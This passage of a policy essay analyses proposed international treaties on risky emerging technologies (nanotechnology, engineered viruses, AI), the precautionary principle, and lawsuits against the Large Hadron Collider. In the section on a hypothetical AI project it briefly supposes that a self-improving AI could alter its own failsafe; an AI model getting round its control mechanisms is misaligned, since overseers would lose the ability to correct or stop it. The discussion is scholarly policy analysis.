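Wilson did not trust scientists to judge the risks of their own work, and he used the Large Hadron Collider to explain why. Scientists at CERN, which built the collider, wrote nearly all of its safety reports and found no danger. Martin Rees, however, put the risk of a global catastrophe at about one in 50 million. Nine days after the collider started up in 2008, a faulty electrical connection melted and released a ton of helium into the tunnel, which stopped the machine for 14 months.

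Wilson thought that such accidents weakened CERN's credibility. A helium leak is little evidence of whether the physicists were right about black holes, but his argument about incentives doesn't depend on the leak. By mid-range estimates the project had taken fourteen years and at least $8 billion, so anyone involved would have found it hard to conclude that it should not run. He wanted to make independent risk assessment compulsory for any work on a technology that might cause a catastrophe.

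The treaty would also have regulated scientists personally, requiring them to train in the dangers of their field and follow a code of conduct under which they monitored themselves, their colleagues and their supervisors. To enforce the code, Wilson proposed professional bodies modelled on American state bar associations, which practising lawyers must join and which require members to report serious misconduct by other lawyers. The international experts would define ethical conduct, and national bodies would adapt the rules to local needs. The same rules would apply to government and private research, which was sensible given how much of the work was moving into companies.

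Another subsidiary body would review dangerous publications. It could make authors remove sensitive details when the risk of releasing the information outweighed the benefit, but Wilson did not want it to suppress whole papers. He had in mind the studies of the altered bird flu virus, which an American advisory board had recommended that the journals Science and Nature not print in full. The journals complied even though the board had no legal power over them.

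Wilson wanted to make such decisions binding. But he reported in the popular article that the journals later published the bird flu studies with the board's support, which complicates his case. The same experts had reached two different conclusions about the same research. A legal power to censor would have made their first conclusion harder to reverse, and no power could have recalled the studies once they were published.

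The treaty would give the public a larger role than most treaties do. The expert body would include civil society members, and Wilson also proposed a forum on which technologies people wanted, with a subsidiary body to organise events and collect opinions. The experts would have to invite and consider public comments before any major decision that was not urgent. Civil society groups could attend negotiations as observers, as they do under the convention on trade in endangered species, which admits qualified groups unless a third of the parties object. States would also have to distribute information about emerging technologies without waiting for people to ask, in whatever way suited their culture.

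### An AI project under the treaty

Suppose the treaty is in force in 2013, the United States has joined, and a software company in California hires twenty people to build a program that can improve its own design. The company has no dangerous materials, only desks and rented servers, and many people in the field consider its aim hopeless.

The experts would first have to decide whether the project was dangerous enough to regulate. Wilson called for precaution when there were "reasonable grounds for concern", and he believed that no existing AI could cause a catastrophe, so the experts would have to base that decision on what the program might become. They would have little more than a business plan and some early code to examine, whereas with an engineered virus they could look at how often it killed ferrets and how easily it spread among them.

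If a decision were made to act on general AI, the permit rule would be the treaty's strongest tool. A company would need approval before starting a project, and would have to submit an impact statement and take account of an independent assessment. This is useful for AI because the review comes before the machine exists. However, it is hard to define what needs a permit. Plenty of ordinary software, such as a spam filter, adjusts itself as it receives new data, so a broad definition would cover much of the software industry. A narrow one would encourage companies to describe their projects as something else. For viruses, experts could at least list organisms or genetic sequences.

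The rules on personal conduct would also apply at the company if its programmers counted as scientists. They would have to learn about the risks of self-improving AI, though Wilson's own example of training concerned people who work with engineered viruses. They would also have to report a manager who ordered them to disable a safeguard. Outsiders might find it very hard to tell from the code whether anything was wrong, so requiring insiders to report problems could be more useful for AI than for biology.

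The laboratory rules fit AI research badly. The company might have to register its office and open its records to inspectors, but Wilson's main safety standard for the most dangerous research was the highest grade of biological containment, and he offered no equivalent for software. He wanted some laboratories to install advanced firewalls, but these were meant to prevent theft, not to stop a self-improving program from escaping. He also proposed limiting the number of laboratories, which would achieve little if the work could run on rented computers anywhere.

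If the team wrote a paper explaining how to build such a program, the publication rule would let reviewers make the team remove the crucial steps. But a company with a commercial lead already has good reasons to keep those steps secret, and the rule would do nothing about a dangerous program that the company never describes in public.

Only one of the example requirements in Wilson's outline was specific to AI. He suggested that states might have to require an approved failsafe mechanism in every superintelligent AI with "direct or indirect control over weapons systems". The Californian program controls no weapons, so the requirement would not apply unless the experts read "indirect" very broadly, perhaps to include a machine that could persuade people or break into military computers. The requirement would also come late, because it covers only AI that is already superintelligent. Wilson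 had noted that an AI able to change its own programming would be difficult to control, and such an AI might change the failsafe too.

Apart from this suggestion and the AI specialists on the expert body, he wrote hardly any provisions specifically for AI. He was sketching a framework, and it would have been foolish to fix technical rules in 2013 for machines nobody knew how to build, so he relied on the expert body instead. Governments joining the treaty would therefore have accepted a regulator and a voting rule for AI without knowing what either would eventually require. They might accept such an arrangement for refrigerants, where they can see roughly what they are giving up, but it is a lot to ask for a technology that might bring enormous economic and military power.

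### Who would host the treaty?

Somebody would also have to organise the negotiations. In the law review article, Wilson suggested the United Nations, because it had money and political weight, or the World Health Organization (WHO), which already worked on laboratory safety. Wilson and Baum examined the options more thoroughly and found a problem with each.

The UN General Assembly is the most common source of global treaties, but only member countries and certain UN bodies can put an item on its agenda. The Economic and Social Council gives more than 3,500 non-governmental organisations some consultative status, but there, too, only countries can propose the text of a treaty. UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, had a commission of 18 scholars working on the ethics of technology. UNESCO generally preferred soft law, and most of its treaties dealt with uncontentious subjects.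 The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had strong expertise in the science and economics, but only 34 members, all of which Wilson and Baum described as developed countries.

Including AI made it harder to choose an agency for the treaty. The WHO had concluded only one treaty, on tobacco, and was short of money, and Wilson and Baum thought that AI fell outside its public health mandate. The UN Environment Programme had much more experience, having initiated the ozone convention and another on shipments of hazardous waste, but AI and engineered viruses both seemed to fall outside its mandate. With all the technologies in one treaty, an agency that suited one was likely to be wrong for another.

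They therefore thought a new international body was perhaps the best option. An existing organisation or an international conference could create it, and bodies such as the WHO could take part. One model was the International Union for Conservation of Nature, a network of more than 200 governments and 900 non-governmental organisations, which had drafted the convention on trade in endangered species. Another was a chemicals management scheme that the WHO and the UN Environment Programme ran together and that had recently looked at nanotechnology.

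A new body would not solve what Wilson and Baum called "treaty fatigue". Some poorer countries lacked the staff and money to administer more treaties, and some richer ones disliked international law or did not want to pay for new obligations. The body would also delay the binding rules that Wilson had wanted states to agree on quickly, because it would study the benefits, risks and ethics of emerging technologies before drafting a treaty.

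## Should a treaty ban a technology, allow only peaceful use, or begin as a framework?

Wilson's treaty would have given a powerful regulator authority over all three technologies from the start. Howard had sketched two treaties for nanotechnology in 2002, one allowing only peaceful uses and the other banning the field outright. In 2006 Abbott and colleagues had proposed a nanotechnology treaty that would have restricted almost nothing at first. These writers disagreed about what the danger was and how much governments would give up to avoid it.

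### Peaceful use only

Howard made his first draft, Version A, by rewriting the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which opens space to all countries and bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit. He replaced outer space with "inner space", his name for the world of atoms and molecules, and printed the original wording after each article for comparison. He meant both drafts to stimulate debate and even attract criticism, not to serve as a basis for negotiation.

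Under Article I of Version A, every state is free to explore and engineer matter at this scale, for the benefit of all countries, and states are to encourage cooperation in research. The main restriction, Howard's Article IV, forbids states to develop, test or deploy any nanotechnological weapon anywhere, however limited its effects. This goes further than the 1967 treaty, which forbids weapons of mass destruction in orbit and the testing of any weapon on the Moon. Howard's version would still allow military personnel to do research for peaceful purposes.

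Governments would have argued about that article immediately. In March 2002 the US Army had given the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $50 million for an institute to design uniforms that could block biological weapons, deflect bullets and stiffen into a cast around an injury. Version A doesn't make clear whether making armour, which isn't a weapon, counts as a peaceful purpose. Howard himself asked who would draw the line between defensive and offensive work, and where.

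Article VI would require companies and universities to have government authorisation and continuing supervision for their nanotechnology, and the government would answer internationally for what they did. Very few private organisations could operate in space in 1967, but the same rule for nanotechnology would require a licence for every laboratory in the field, probably the heaviest burden in the draft. Under Article VII, a state would also be liable for damage that its nanotechnology caused in another member country.

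States would have to tell the UN Secretary-General, the public and other scientists about their work as far as practicable, and warn immediately of anything that could endanger life or health. The consultation rule fits nanotechnology less well. The space treaty requires a state to consult others before an experiment that could interfere with their activities in space. Howard kept this condition, so a government would have to consult if its experiment might interfere with another country's nanotechnology, but not if it might poison that country's people. A separate duty to avoid harmful contamination covers that danger but does not require consultation.

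Version A creates no organisation and relies on the Secretary-General to pass on information and on the parties to inspect one another. Howard knew his model had limits, since nanotechnology would involve far more facilities, and many more kinds of them, than space exploration. He suggested borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention and from the draft inspection agreement for biological weapons.

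### A ban on the whole field

Version B follows Joy's view that the knowledge itself is dangerous. Its preamble says that no purpose can justify nanotechnology and that regulation cannot stop people from accumulating the expertise to misuse it. It also calls the field "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Howard took those words from the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who wrote them in 1949 when advising the US government not to develop the hydrogen bomb.

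Under Article I, states would promise never to engage in, support or encourage nanotechnology. Article II would make inner space an international protectorate that no country or company could own. Governments would have to report any suspected research to a new Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology, open to all parties. The organisation would run a worldwide monitoring system, carry out challenge inspections and certify how well each government was enforcing the ban at home. If a government failed to enforce it, the organisation could refer that government to the UN Security Council. Howard left the organisation's structure and procedures to an annex, which he did not write.

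Howard's organisation would have had a similar name to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons but a much bigger job, because it would have had to stop a branch of science rather than certain uses of one.

It would also have had to decide where that branch began, because neither draft defines nanotechnology. In his article Howard used a dictionary definition, which covers technology at dimensions below 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), especially the manipulation of individual atoms and molecules. Much ordinary chemistry works with molecules of that size. A post on the Foresight Institute's website objected that Version B, if enforceable, would essentially halt all scientific and technological advance. That was an exaggeration, but nothing in the draft rules it out. Howard accepted in a footnote that a treaty protecting the interior of the atom would logically end nuclear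 weapons, nuclear power and nuclear research as well.

### Why Howard thought states had to choose

Howard argued that governments could write a treaty that allows only peaceful use of a technology (Version A) or one that bans it (Version B), but could not merge the two, because Version A guarantees a freedom that Version B treats as a crime. Version A assumes the danger lies in what hostile people might do with a useful technology, so states should share research and forbid weapons. Version B assumes the danger lies in the technology itself, so sharing research would spread it.

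A narrower ban would have been possible, though. Abbott reports that the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, wanted to suspend research on molecular self-assembly and self-replication and put the rest of nanotechnology under strong public oversight. That would have covered the self-copying machines that Joy feared without stopping work on most new materials.

Howard did not discuss this compromise, but he quoted Kurzweil's opinion that nanotechnology without self-replication was neither practical nor economically feasible. If Kurzweil was right, a ban on self-copying machines would amount to a ban on the field. His claim soon proved too strong, as the environmental campaigner Blackwelder (2008) reported in *Comment Two on A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* that more than 600 consumer products contained nanoparticles, which do not copy themselves.

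Howard expected governments to prefer regulation because they had already invested so much in the field. The United States began its national programme with $497 million and increased the budget to $604 million for 2002. Other governments spent $835 million in 2001, more than two and a half times the 1997 total. Under Version B, all of them would have had to write off that investment because of weapons nobody had built.

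### The case against a ban

Hughes accepted that the danger was real but thought that bans on these technologies "cannot and will not be implemented". He argued partly from the history of nuclear weapons. After the Second World War, many scientists and peace activists wanted states to renounce the bomb, but they never had enough political support. Nuclear power made their task harder because the industry produces material that can also be used in bombs. In 1957 governments settled for an agency to oversee peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Hughes concluded that a complete ban had never been politically feasible for a technology with large benefits.

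The European ban on heritable changes to human genes is a partial counterexample, since such changes might prevent disease. But that ban is regional and did not require closing an industry. Hughes's history is therefore good evidence against Version B. It is much weaker evidence against Version A, because states have agreed to ban chemical and biological weapons while keeping the industries that could make them.

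Hughes also thought that countries needed dangerous research for their own defence. The Soviet Union and several other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded their weapons programmes. A country that had stopped all work on anthrax or smallpox could not have developed vaccines and detectors against them. Hughes expected the same problem with nanotechnology and robotics, where the countries that obeyed a ban would know least about what the others were building.

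Howard's article contains a reply to this. Terrorists, he wrote, can acquire such weapons only by stealing from a highly developed body of knowledge and equipment, which governments were creating. He also quoted Joy's objection to a defence proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler, a shield of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous self-copying ones. Joy feared that the shield might malfunction and attack the living things it was supposed to protect. These answers are reasonable when the enemy is a small group, but they do not help against a hostile government with its own laboratories. The Soviet programme shows that such a threat was plausible.

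Hughes also argued that nature threatens people too, and that new technologies might help against bird flu, SARS (a respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003), rapid climate change or an asteroid. He suggested that over several decades, giving up technology might endanger humanity's survival more than developing it would. He did not estimate either risk, so the argument shows only that a ban has its own dangers, which need to be weighed against those it removes. The argument is most persuasive for biology, where research on the same viruses can produce both weapons and vaccines.

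Instead of a ban, Hughes wanted international agencies strong enough to overrule governments and companies. He admitted that this might sound as quixotic as abolishing the technologies. His answer, which a supporter of a ban could also give, was that political opinion had often been wrong about what could happen. Seventeen years earlier, for example, most people had expected the Cold War to last well into the next century.

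The American law professor Glenn Harlan Reynolds also opposed prohibiting nanotechnology in a 2003 article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. He preferred modest regulation of civilian research to either a ban or confining the technology to the military. His article discusses the Foresight Institute's guidelines, a voluntary code for the field. According to Hughes, the guidelines would make self-copying machines depend on particular materials or limit how far the machines could multiply.

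But modest rules may come too late. Howard saw that diplomats could hardly design controls until they knew what nanotechnology could do, but he warned that if they waited to find out, it might be too late to contain it. Both of his treaties faced this difficulty, because a licensing system would have to catch up with thousands of existing projects and a ban would have to close them.

Howard saw no realistic chance of early negotiations and asked only that governments start to discuss the subject. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, had listed new weapons of mass destruction as a possible topic since 1978 but had never taken it up, and Howard thought the Conference was too deadlocked to begin now. A few months later, Gsponer (2002) supported Howard's proposal in the same journal, in *From the Lab to the Battlefield?*, an article on nanotechnology and a new generation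 of nuclear weapons.

### A treaty that starts almost empty

Abbott and colleagues had a different answer to the problem of timing. States could set up the institutions first and decide on the rules once they understood the risks. The authors set four requirements for any system of regulation:

- It had to be flexible, because nobody could foresee what products and risks nanotechnology would bring over the next decade or two.
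- It had to be innovative. Regulators lacked the data to set ordinary limits on exposure or emissions, so they would have to begin with reporting, guidelines for safe work and schemes in which companies take responsibility for their products. None of this would work without the help of scientists and industry.
- It had to be international, because all industrialised countries were developing nanotechnology, and conflicting rules could lead to trade disputes like those over genetically modified food.
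- It had to be official, because informal discussion groups could not reassure the public or respond with authority after an accident.

They thought a framework convention met all four, and they studied five precedents. The climate convention gave them the idea of a regular conference of the parties that could adopt stronger measures. That conference produced the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which required industrialised countries to cut their emissions. They also admired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, because sceptical governments, including those of the United States and Saudi Arabia, had taken part in its work and so found its conclusions harder to dismiss. A nanotechnology treaty would have a similar scientific committee. They conceded that the climate convention had done little to limit climate change, but blamed the difficulty of the issue more than the form of the treaty.

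The tobacco convention is a more awkward precedent. The World Health Organization planned it as a framework on the advice of two legal experts, Allyn Taylor and Ruth Roemer, who thought states would accept a framework more easily. They also warned that it could cause delay and that political pressure might fade once governments had signed something. Negotiators agreed on much more than a framework, including specific duties on health warnings, advertising and the disclosure of ingredients. More than 150 countries had still ratified the convention by 2008.

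This suggests that a framework can require less than governments would accept. But doctors had known for decades that smoking kills, whereas in 2006 Abbott and colleagues could point to no obvious harm from nanotechnology. Specific duties would have been much harder to write for a danger nobody had yet observed.

Their next example was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, which began as a stopgap containing little more than the principle that each member should offer all the others the same terms of trade. Over almost fifty years, rounds of negotiation turned it into the much stronger World Trade Organization. During that time, members could choose which additional agreements to join, and the rules became fragmented. A nanotechnology treaty that let states choose among its protocols would run the same risk.

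The remaining two precedents were a European directive on water quality and ICANN, the private body that manages internet addresses. The directive supplied the idea that companies, campaigners and citizens should influence decisions, not merely hear about them. The paper treated ICANN as a warning, and cited its board's 2002 conclusion that "a purely private organization will not work" to support the view that regulation had to be official.

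The treaty's duties could grow as evidence of harm emerged. For example, some factory workers who handle a new kind of nanoparticle might develop lung disease while the treaty is in force. Governments would already be reporting on national research, so the scientific committee could compare cases from several countries and judge the evidence. If the evidence was strong enough, the conference could draft a protocol to limit exposure, which each government could choose whether to ratify. Poorer countries might get more time to comply. Governments would not need to spend the first year deciding who should host the talks or how to vote.

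The environmental lawyer Daniel Bodansky, whom Abbott and colleagues quote, saw something like this in the treaties on the ozone layer and cross-border air pollution. Governments that doubted the need for action still joined, and when the evidence improved they could agree on protocols faster. His account shows that starting with a framework can work, but both treaties dealt with pollution that scientists could measure as it built up.

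The paper predicted that nanotechnology would be easier to regulate than the climate. Rules would apply mainly to future products, so governments would not have to close old industries or argue about who was to blame for past emissions. Rich and poor countries also disagreed less about nanotechnology.

### Too early or too late?

The Environmental Law Reporter published the short version in August 2008 with three replies. One was *Regulation, Governance, and Nanotechnology* by Bergeson (2008), a lawyer whose Washington firm helped companies get nanoscale products approved. She liked the proposal and thought the real question might be "not whether, but when" to pursue it.

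Bergeson pointed out that international work had already begun. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had six projects on the safety of manufactured nanomaterials, covering subjects such as testing and exposure. The International Organization for Standardization was working on terminology, measurement and safety. She thought these efforts already served as a loose framework, and that negotiating a treaty would draw people and money away from them. She also expected the negotiations to be bitter and was not sure the young industry would survive them.

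Her point about existing work is good, because those bodies were already doing much of what a framework convention would do in its first years. But they could not adopt binding rules. Abbott and colleagues wanted that power in place before an accident, because there would be no time to create it once one happened.

In *Comment on A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, Rejeski (2008) was more worried about competition between countries. More than 25 had national nanotechnology programmes, and several, including the United States, treated the technology as a matter of prestige. Rejeski, who directed a research project on emerging nanotechnologies at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, thought that any regulation becomes harder "when you wrap the national flag around a technology".

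His recent evidence for this came from nanotechnology. In June 2004, representatives of 25 countries and the European Union met in Virginia to discuss its responsible development. They or their colleagues met again in Brussels, then in Japan, then in Brussels again. People involved tried to draft a simple international code of conduct, but after four years there was no binding code or agreement. This counts against the hope that a new technology would be easy to regulate. There were no old nanotechnology factories to protect, but public and private investment was $12 billion a year, and the investors expected a return.

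Rejeski could still imagine several ways a treaty might come about. The European Union and the United States might make an agreement and extend it through the OECD, although he doubted that the American government of the time would accept anything binding. Large companies might ask for common rules to avoid a different set in every market. A series of accidents might also force governments to act, as disasters had often done in public health. If none of these happened, he thought it might be better to treat nanotechnology as a missed opportunity and try to regulate synthetic biology, the design of new organisms, before it grew too. Most of that research was still in Europe and the United States, so fewer governments would have to agree.

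Blackwelder, writing for Friends of the Earth, wanted the United States and the rest of the world to immediately stop using nanoparticles in consumer products, food and farm chemicals until suitable regulation existed. This was far narrower than Howard's Version B, because it was temporary and aimed at products on sale. One country could have imposed such a halt alone, but a worldwide halt would have required many governments to cooperate, and their companies would have lost sales from the first day. Governments seem unlikely to have agreed to that sooner than to a treaty that mostly involved providing information.

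### From nanotechnology to every new technology

In 2011 Abbott extended the framework idea to emerging technologies in general. He called his proposed treaty the Framework Agreement on Scientific and Technological Innovation and Regulation, with the acronym FASTIR chosen to suggest speed. States could add protocols on particular fields, such as nanotechnology or synthetic biology, or on issues common to many fields, such as how to involve the public in ethical disputes. They would not need to renegotiate the treaty for each new technology.

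He was much more cautious than Wilson about what an international body could do. He wrote that direct international regulation was "not a realistic option". FASTIR would instead coordinate national laws and steer governments towards better ones through persuasion, incentives and pressure from other governments. It would also help countries that lacked the staff or expertise to regulate.

Much of the work would happen below the level of ministers and diplomats. Officials from national agencies would compare methods and warn one another about new products. Scientists, companies, workers and consumers would help assess the products. Abbott cited advisory groups that the United States and the European Union had set up in the 1990s as evidence that this was feasible. The example also shows a risk, because the business group had largely set the agenda for cooperation while the labour group had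 almost stopped functioning.

Abbott preferred the OECD as host because it had a large expert staff and already worked on biotechnology and nanotechnology. He rejected UNESCO because it concentrated on the cultural and human rights side of science and on helping developing countries. The OECD had 30 member states when he wrote, not including Brazil, Russia, India or China, so he proposed special arrangements to let non-members take part. Those might be enough for sharing test results, but a treaty against engineered pandemics could hardly work unless Russia and China took part as equals.

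Abbott could accept such gaps because he was mostly concerned with ordinary risks to health, safety and the environment, and with ethical disputes over drugs that improve thinking or treatments that greatly extend life. He did not base his case on human extinction. Where the main issue was ethical, he thought it might be right for countries to keep different rules. In a footnote, he described a benefit of such differences: people could travel abroad for a medical technique that their own country restricted. Wilson saw such travel as a reason for worldwide rules.

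Both positions make sense for the risks each author had in mind. When a country approves a food additive that its neighbours ban, most of the harm falls on the people who eat it, but careless work on a contagious virus exposes everyone, and persuasion may not be enough to stop it. Wilson's proposal was more ambitious, but his regulator was no easier to create.

A framework convention would have been easier to agree on, but it depends on learning from experience. That could work for a particle that slowly damages workers' lungs, because doctors could find the first cases in time to protect everyone else. But with a self-copying machine or an engineered plague, the first clear evidence of danger might be a catastrophe.

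## How could the law act before anyone could show the hazard?

Regulators usually have test results to examine. Drug companies run trials before they sell a medicine, and carmakers run crash tests. The lawyers who worried about self-copying machines and general AI had no such results, because the dangerous versions did not exist. Nobody could safely release an engineered plague to see how far it would spread. There were no past cases from which to calculate a probability, and experts' guesses ranged from negligible to fifty percent.

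Under a framework convention, governments can wait for evidence. Wilson thought that waiting for evidence of these hazards meant learning by trial and error, when the first error might leave no chance to try again. He relied on the precautionary principle to settle what governments should do in the meantime. The principle has at least twenty definitions by one count, so the effect of a precautionary treaty depends heavily on its wording.

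### An excuse, a permission or a duty

Wilson sorted precautionary clauses by what they make a government do, and he took an example of each from existing agreements.

The negative form of the precautionary principle only removes an excuse for inaction. Under Article 3(3) of the UN climate convention, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing" action. A government that does nothing because scientists are only 90 percent sure what is warming the planet goes against the article, but it would be in a better position if it gave no reason. Wilson added that the word "should" makes the article non-binding. He combined this provision with the article's opening sentence, which recommends precautionary measures but also uses "should".

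The exception form lets each government decide whether to take precautions. Wilson's example was Article 5.7 of the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which lets countries restrict food imports when the evidence is incomplete. He objected that protection would be uneven and so would not work against a hazard that could cross every border. He still saw a use for a similar exception in his own treaty, which might otherwise conflict with WTO free-trade rules.

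He wanted the affirmative form, which obliges governments to act. His model was a rule under the convention on trade in endangered species. When governments are unsure how rare a species is, or how trade affects it, they "shall" act in the best interest of conserving it. More specific obligations put this into practice. Before governments can delist a species on the most protected list, for example, they must move it to a list that still allows only regulated trade and monitor it there for a set time.

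This precedent is weaker than Wilson made it look. The rule is in an annex to a resolution that the member countries adopted in 1994, and a resolution does not bind them as the treaty does. Wilson cited it as Annex 4 of the convention, which has no such annex. The rule also deals with an easier kind of doubt. Biologists can count rhinoceroses, and when the count is uncertain, the cautious choice is still clear. With a new technology, people may also disagree about which choice is cautious.

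### "Reasonable grounds for concern"

Suppose an oil company wants to send swarms of microscopic robots into the ground to look for oil, an idea researchers were already working on when Wilson wrote. Under Wilson's proposal, his body of experts would first study whatever data exist. If the data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that the risk was above the acceptable level, every member state would have duties, which might include regulating the robots in a prescribed way or prohibiting them until researchers knew more. To continue, the company would have to rebut the concern.

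This rule is milder than making every inventor prove that an invention is safe. A company has to show that the experts are mistaken only after they have found a reason for concern.

Wilson took the phrase from the European Commission's 2000 paper on the precautionary principle. He left out some of the conditions the Commission attached to it. Officials were supposed to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and to review their measures as the science improved.

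The experts would still need data, and Wilson conceded that states would probably not impose widespread regulations on entirely "speculative" risks. In 2013 there were arguments about the risk from superintelligence but no measurements of it. He therefore added a rule for risks whose probability nobody can work out, taken from a 2006 article by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The experts would identify an extremely bad worst case, however unlikely, and the steps needed to prevent it. States would have to take those steps if the cost was modest and left enough money for other crucial purposes. Wilson's AI example was an approved failsafe in any superintelligent machine that controls weapons.

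The limit on cost makes the rule easier for governments to accept, but the limit is hard to apply to this example. Nobody in 2013 knew how to build a failsafe that would restrain a superintelligent machine, so nobody could say whether the cost would be modest. If the only reliable failsafe was to keep such machines away from weapons, a military power might consider the cost enormous.

Wilson also suggested a much stronger measure, for which he set no cost limit. States could ban or restrict a technology whose risk nobody can quantify, until scientists prove that they can keep any harm below the level of a catastrophe. For example, laboratories might have to stop making certain deadly viruses until experts had shown that a vaccine would prevent deaths on a global scale. The advantage is that experts can judge the vaccine without knowing how likely the virus is to escape, but researchers may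 need the virus to test the vaccine.

The trigger also depends on an acceptable level of risk, which Wilson did not specify and which is hard to set. Martin Rees's figure for the Large Hadron Collider, a one in 50 million chance of killing 6.5 billion people, is equivalent to 130 deaths on average. Some people would accept that risk to learn how the universe works, but others would ask why they should bear any of it, and physicists have no special authority to answer them.

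That was partly why Wilson wanted members of civil society among the experts. He had criticised the Cartagena Protocol for letting politicians in each country decide how much risk was acceptable, but his own treaty would have given a committee much the same political choice. Unlike later AI treaty proposals that set limits on computing power, it had no numerical threshold that a company could use to tell in advance whether it might be affected.

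### Precaution against a machine nobody had built

Twelve years earlier, Lin-Easton (2001), a new law graduate of the University of Hawaii, had tried to apply precaution to molecular nanotechnology in *It's Time for the Environmentalists to Think Small--Real Small*. This technology, which was still mostly theoretical, would build things by placing individual atoms and molecules. The worst case was "global ecophagy", in which self-copying machines turn the living world into more copies of themselves.

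Some scientists thought such machines impossible and called the people working on them a "lunatic fringe". Lin-Easton replied that the disagreement was irrelevant, because the precautionary principle exists for cases in which scientists disagree. That goes too far, because a government that doesn't wait for certainty may still need some way to tell a disputed danger from an imaginary one. Wilson's "reasonable grounds" were meant to provide it.

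Lin-Easton found four elements in the various versions of the principle and applied them to nanotechnology:

- Its developers would have to prove it safe. They would also have to monitor its effects and pay for any harm, partly through bonds posted in advance.
- Before anyone used it, decision-makers would have to examine the alternatives, perhaps including doing nothing.
- Governments, companies and individual researchers would have a duty to act before harm occurred.
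- The decisions would have to be open and democratic, and include everyone the technology would affect.

The burden of proof was the biggest problem. A researcher designing a machine to clean polluted soil could hardly prove that nobody would use the design to cause harm. Lin-Easton's article leaves open how much assurance the law should demand and whether anyone can separate safe research from hazardous research.

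The duty to consider doing nothing was a legal version of Bill Joy's proposal for relinquishment. Lin-Easton described relinquishment as the strictest form of the precautionary principle, but thought it at best unlikely that any government would agree to it. The United States was investing heavily in nanotechnology and had shown little support for precaution in international agreements.

A ban also faced a moral objection. Enthusiasts promised solar cells cheap and tough enough to pave roads, clean water from household machines, and tiny robots that would break down toxic waste. If they were right, a ban would leave people to suffer pollution and disease that the technology could have ended. Hughes later made a similar argument about engineered organisms and AI.

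This objection is serious for Wilson's worst-case rule. His experts could imagine a self-copying machine escaping from a laboratory, but they could equally imagine a natural plague killing hundreds of millions of people because a ban had stopped the research that would have cured it. If states must prevent both, the rule gives them no guidance on whether to ban the research. Supporters of a ban can reply that governments can lift it later, whereas extinction is permanent. That is a good reason to fear extinction more, although deaths during the ban would also be permanent.

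The objection has much less force against safeguards that let the work continue. The Foresight Institute's voluntary guidelines and the research around them included several for self-copying machines. Engineers could design the machines to copy themselves only while a central computer broadcasts the instructions, so that switching off the transmitter would stop them. They could also design a machine to fail completely if its instructions contained a single error. These safeguards don't require anyone to know the probability of a disaster, and some might well be cheap.

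Lin-Easton complained that the guidelines had no real means of enforcement and relied on researchers to behave well. Wilson's treaty could have made rules like these binding. But engineers had developed the nanotechnology guidelines over many years, and Wilson had nothing nearly as specific for AI.

### The collider in court

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider took this problem to court. They feared that its collisions might create a small black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Some also feared a runaway reaction involving a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole. CERN said there was no danger. In *The Black Hole Case*, the American law professor Johnson (2009) traced lawsuits in Switzerland, Germany and the United States and at the European Court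 of Human Rights, and found that none had led to a ruling on whether the collider was safe.

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider project. The only American law that might apply to a machine in Europe was the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that American involvement was too small to qualify as a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. The court therefore dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

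Wagner and Sancho had also relied on two European policy documents, one of them on the precautionary principle. Judge Helen Gillmor rejected that argument at the hearing because neither was part of American law. Wilson's treaty could have created the missing legal duty only if the United States had joined it and made it enforceable in American courts. Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but belonged in politics.

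Wagner appealed and lost again in August 2010, when the collider was already running. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that he had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. Even if it were, an order against the US government would have changed nothing, because CERN, not the US government, controlled the collider, and nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

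Wilson focused on the first reason and concluded that the risk of a very unlikely catastrophe is nearly impossible to challenge in American courts. The second reason is just as important, because even judges who believed everything Wagner told them could not have prevented the disaster he feared by ruling in his favour.

European claimants had different problems. A Swiss court dismissed one action because a treaty gives CERN immunity from legal process in Switzerland. Gabriele Schröter tried to make the German government use its CERN membership to stop the collider from running at full power, but she lost in the lower courts in 2008. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) then refused to take up her complaint, which invoked the right to life, because she had not substantiated it sufficiently. A news report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), quotes the court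 as finding her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". The judges added that the overwhelming majority of scientists saw no danger.

The German ruling is the most useful one for judging Wilson's proposal. The court asked Schröter for a coherent explanation of how the Earth might be destroyed, not proof that it would be. That standard is close to requiring reasonable grounds for concern, so Wilson's experts might well have rejected her case too.

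Wilson seems to have mixed up some of the claimants. He named Otto Rössler as the person whose application the European Court of Human Rights refused by email, but the email, as Johnson cites it, concerns *Goritschnig v. Österreich*, a case against Austria. Wilson also described Schröter as a biochemist with more than 300 papers whom some call the father of chaos theory. That sounds like Rössler, who was known for his work on chaos.

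A court in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia later went further than the other courts. According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, it relied on CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports, and the state's justice ministry announced that, given the state of science, a hazard was "impossible".

### When the safety report may be wrong

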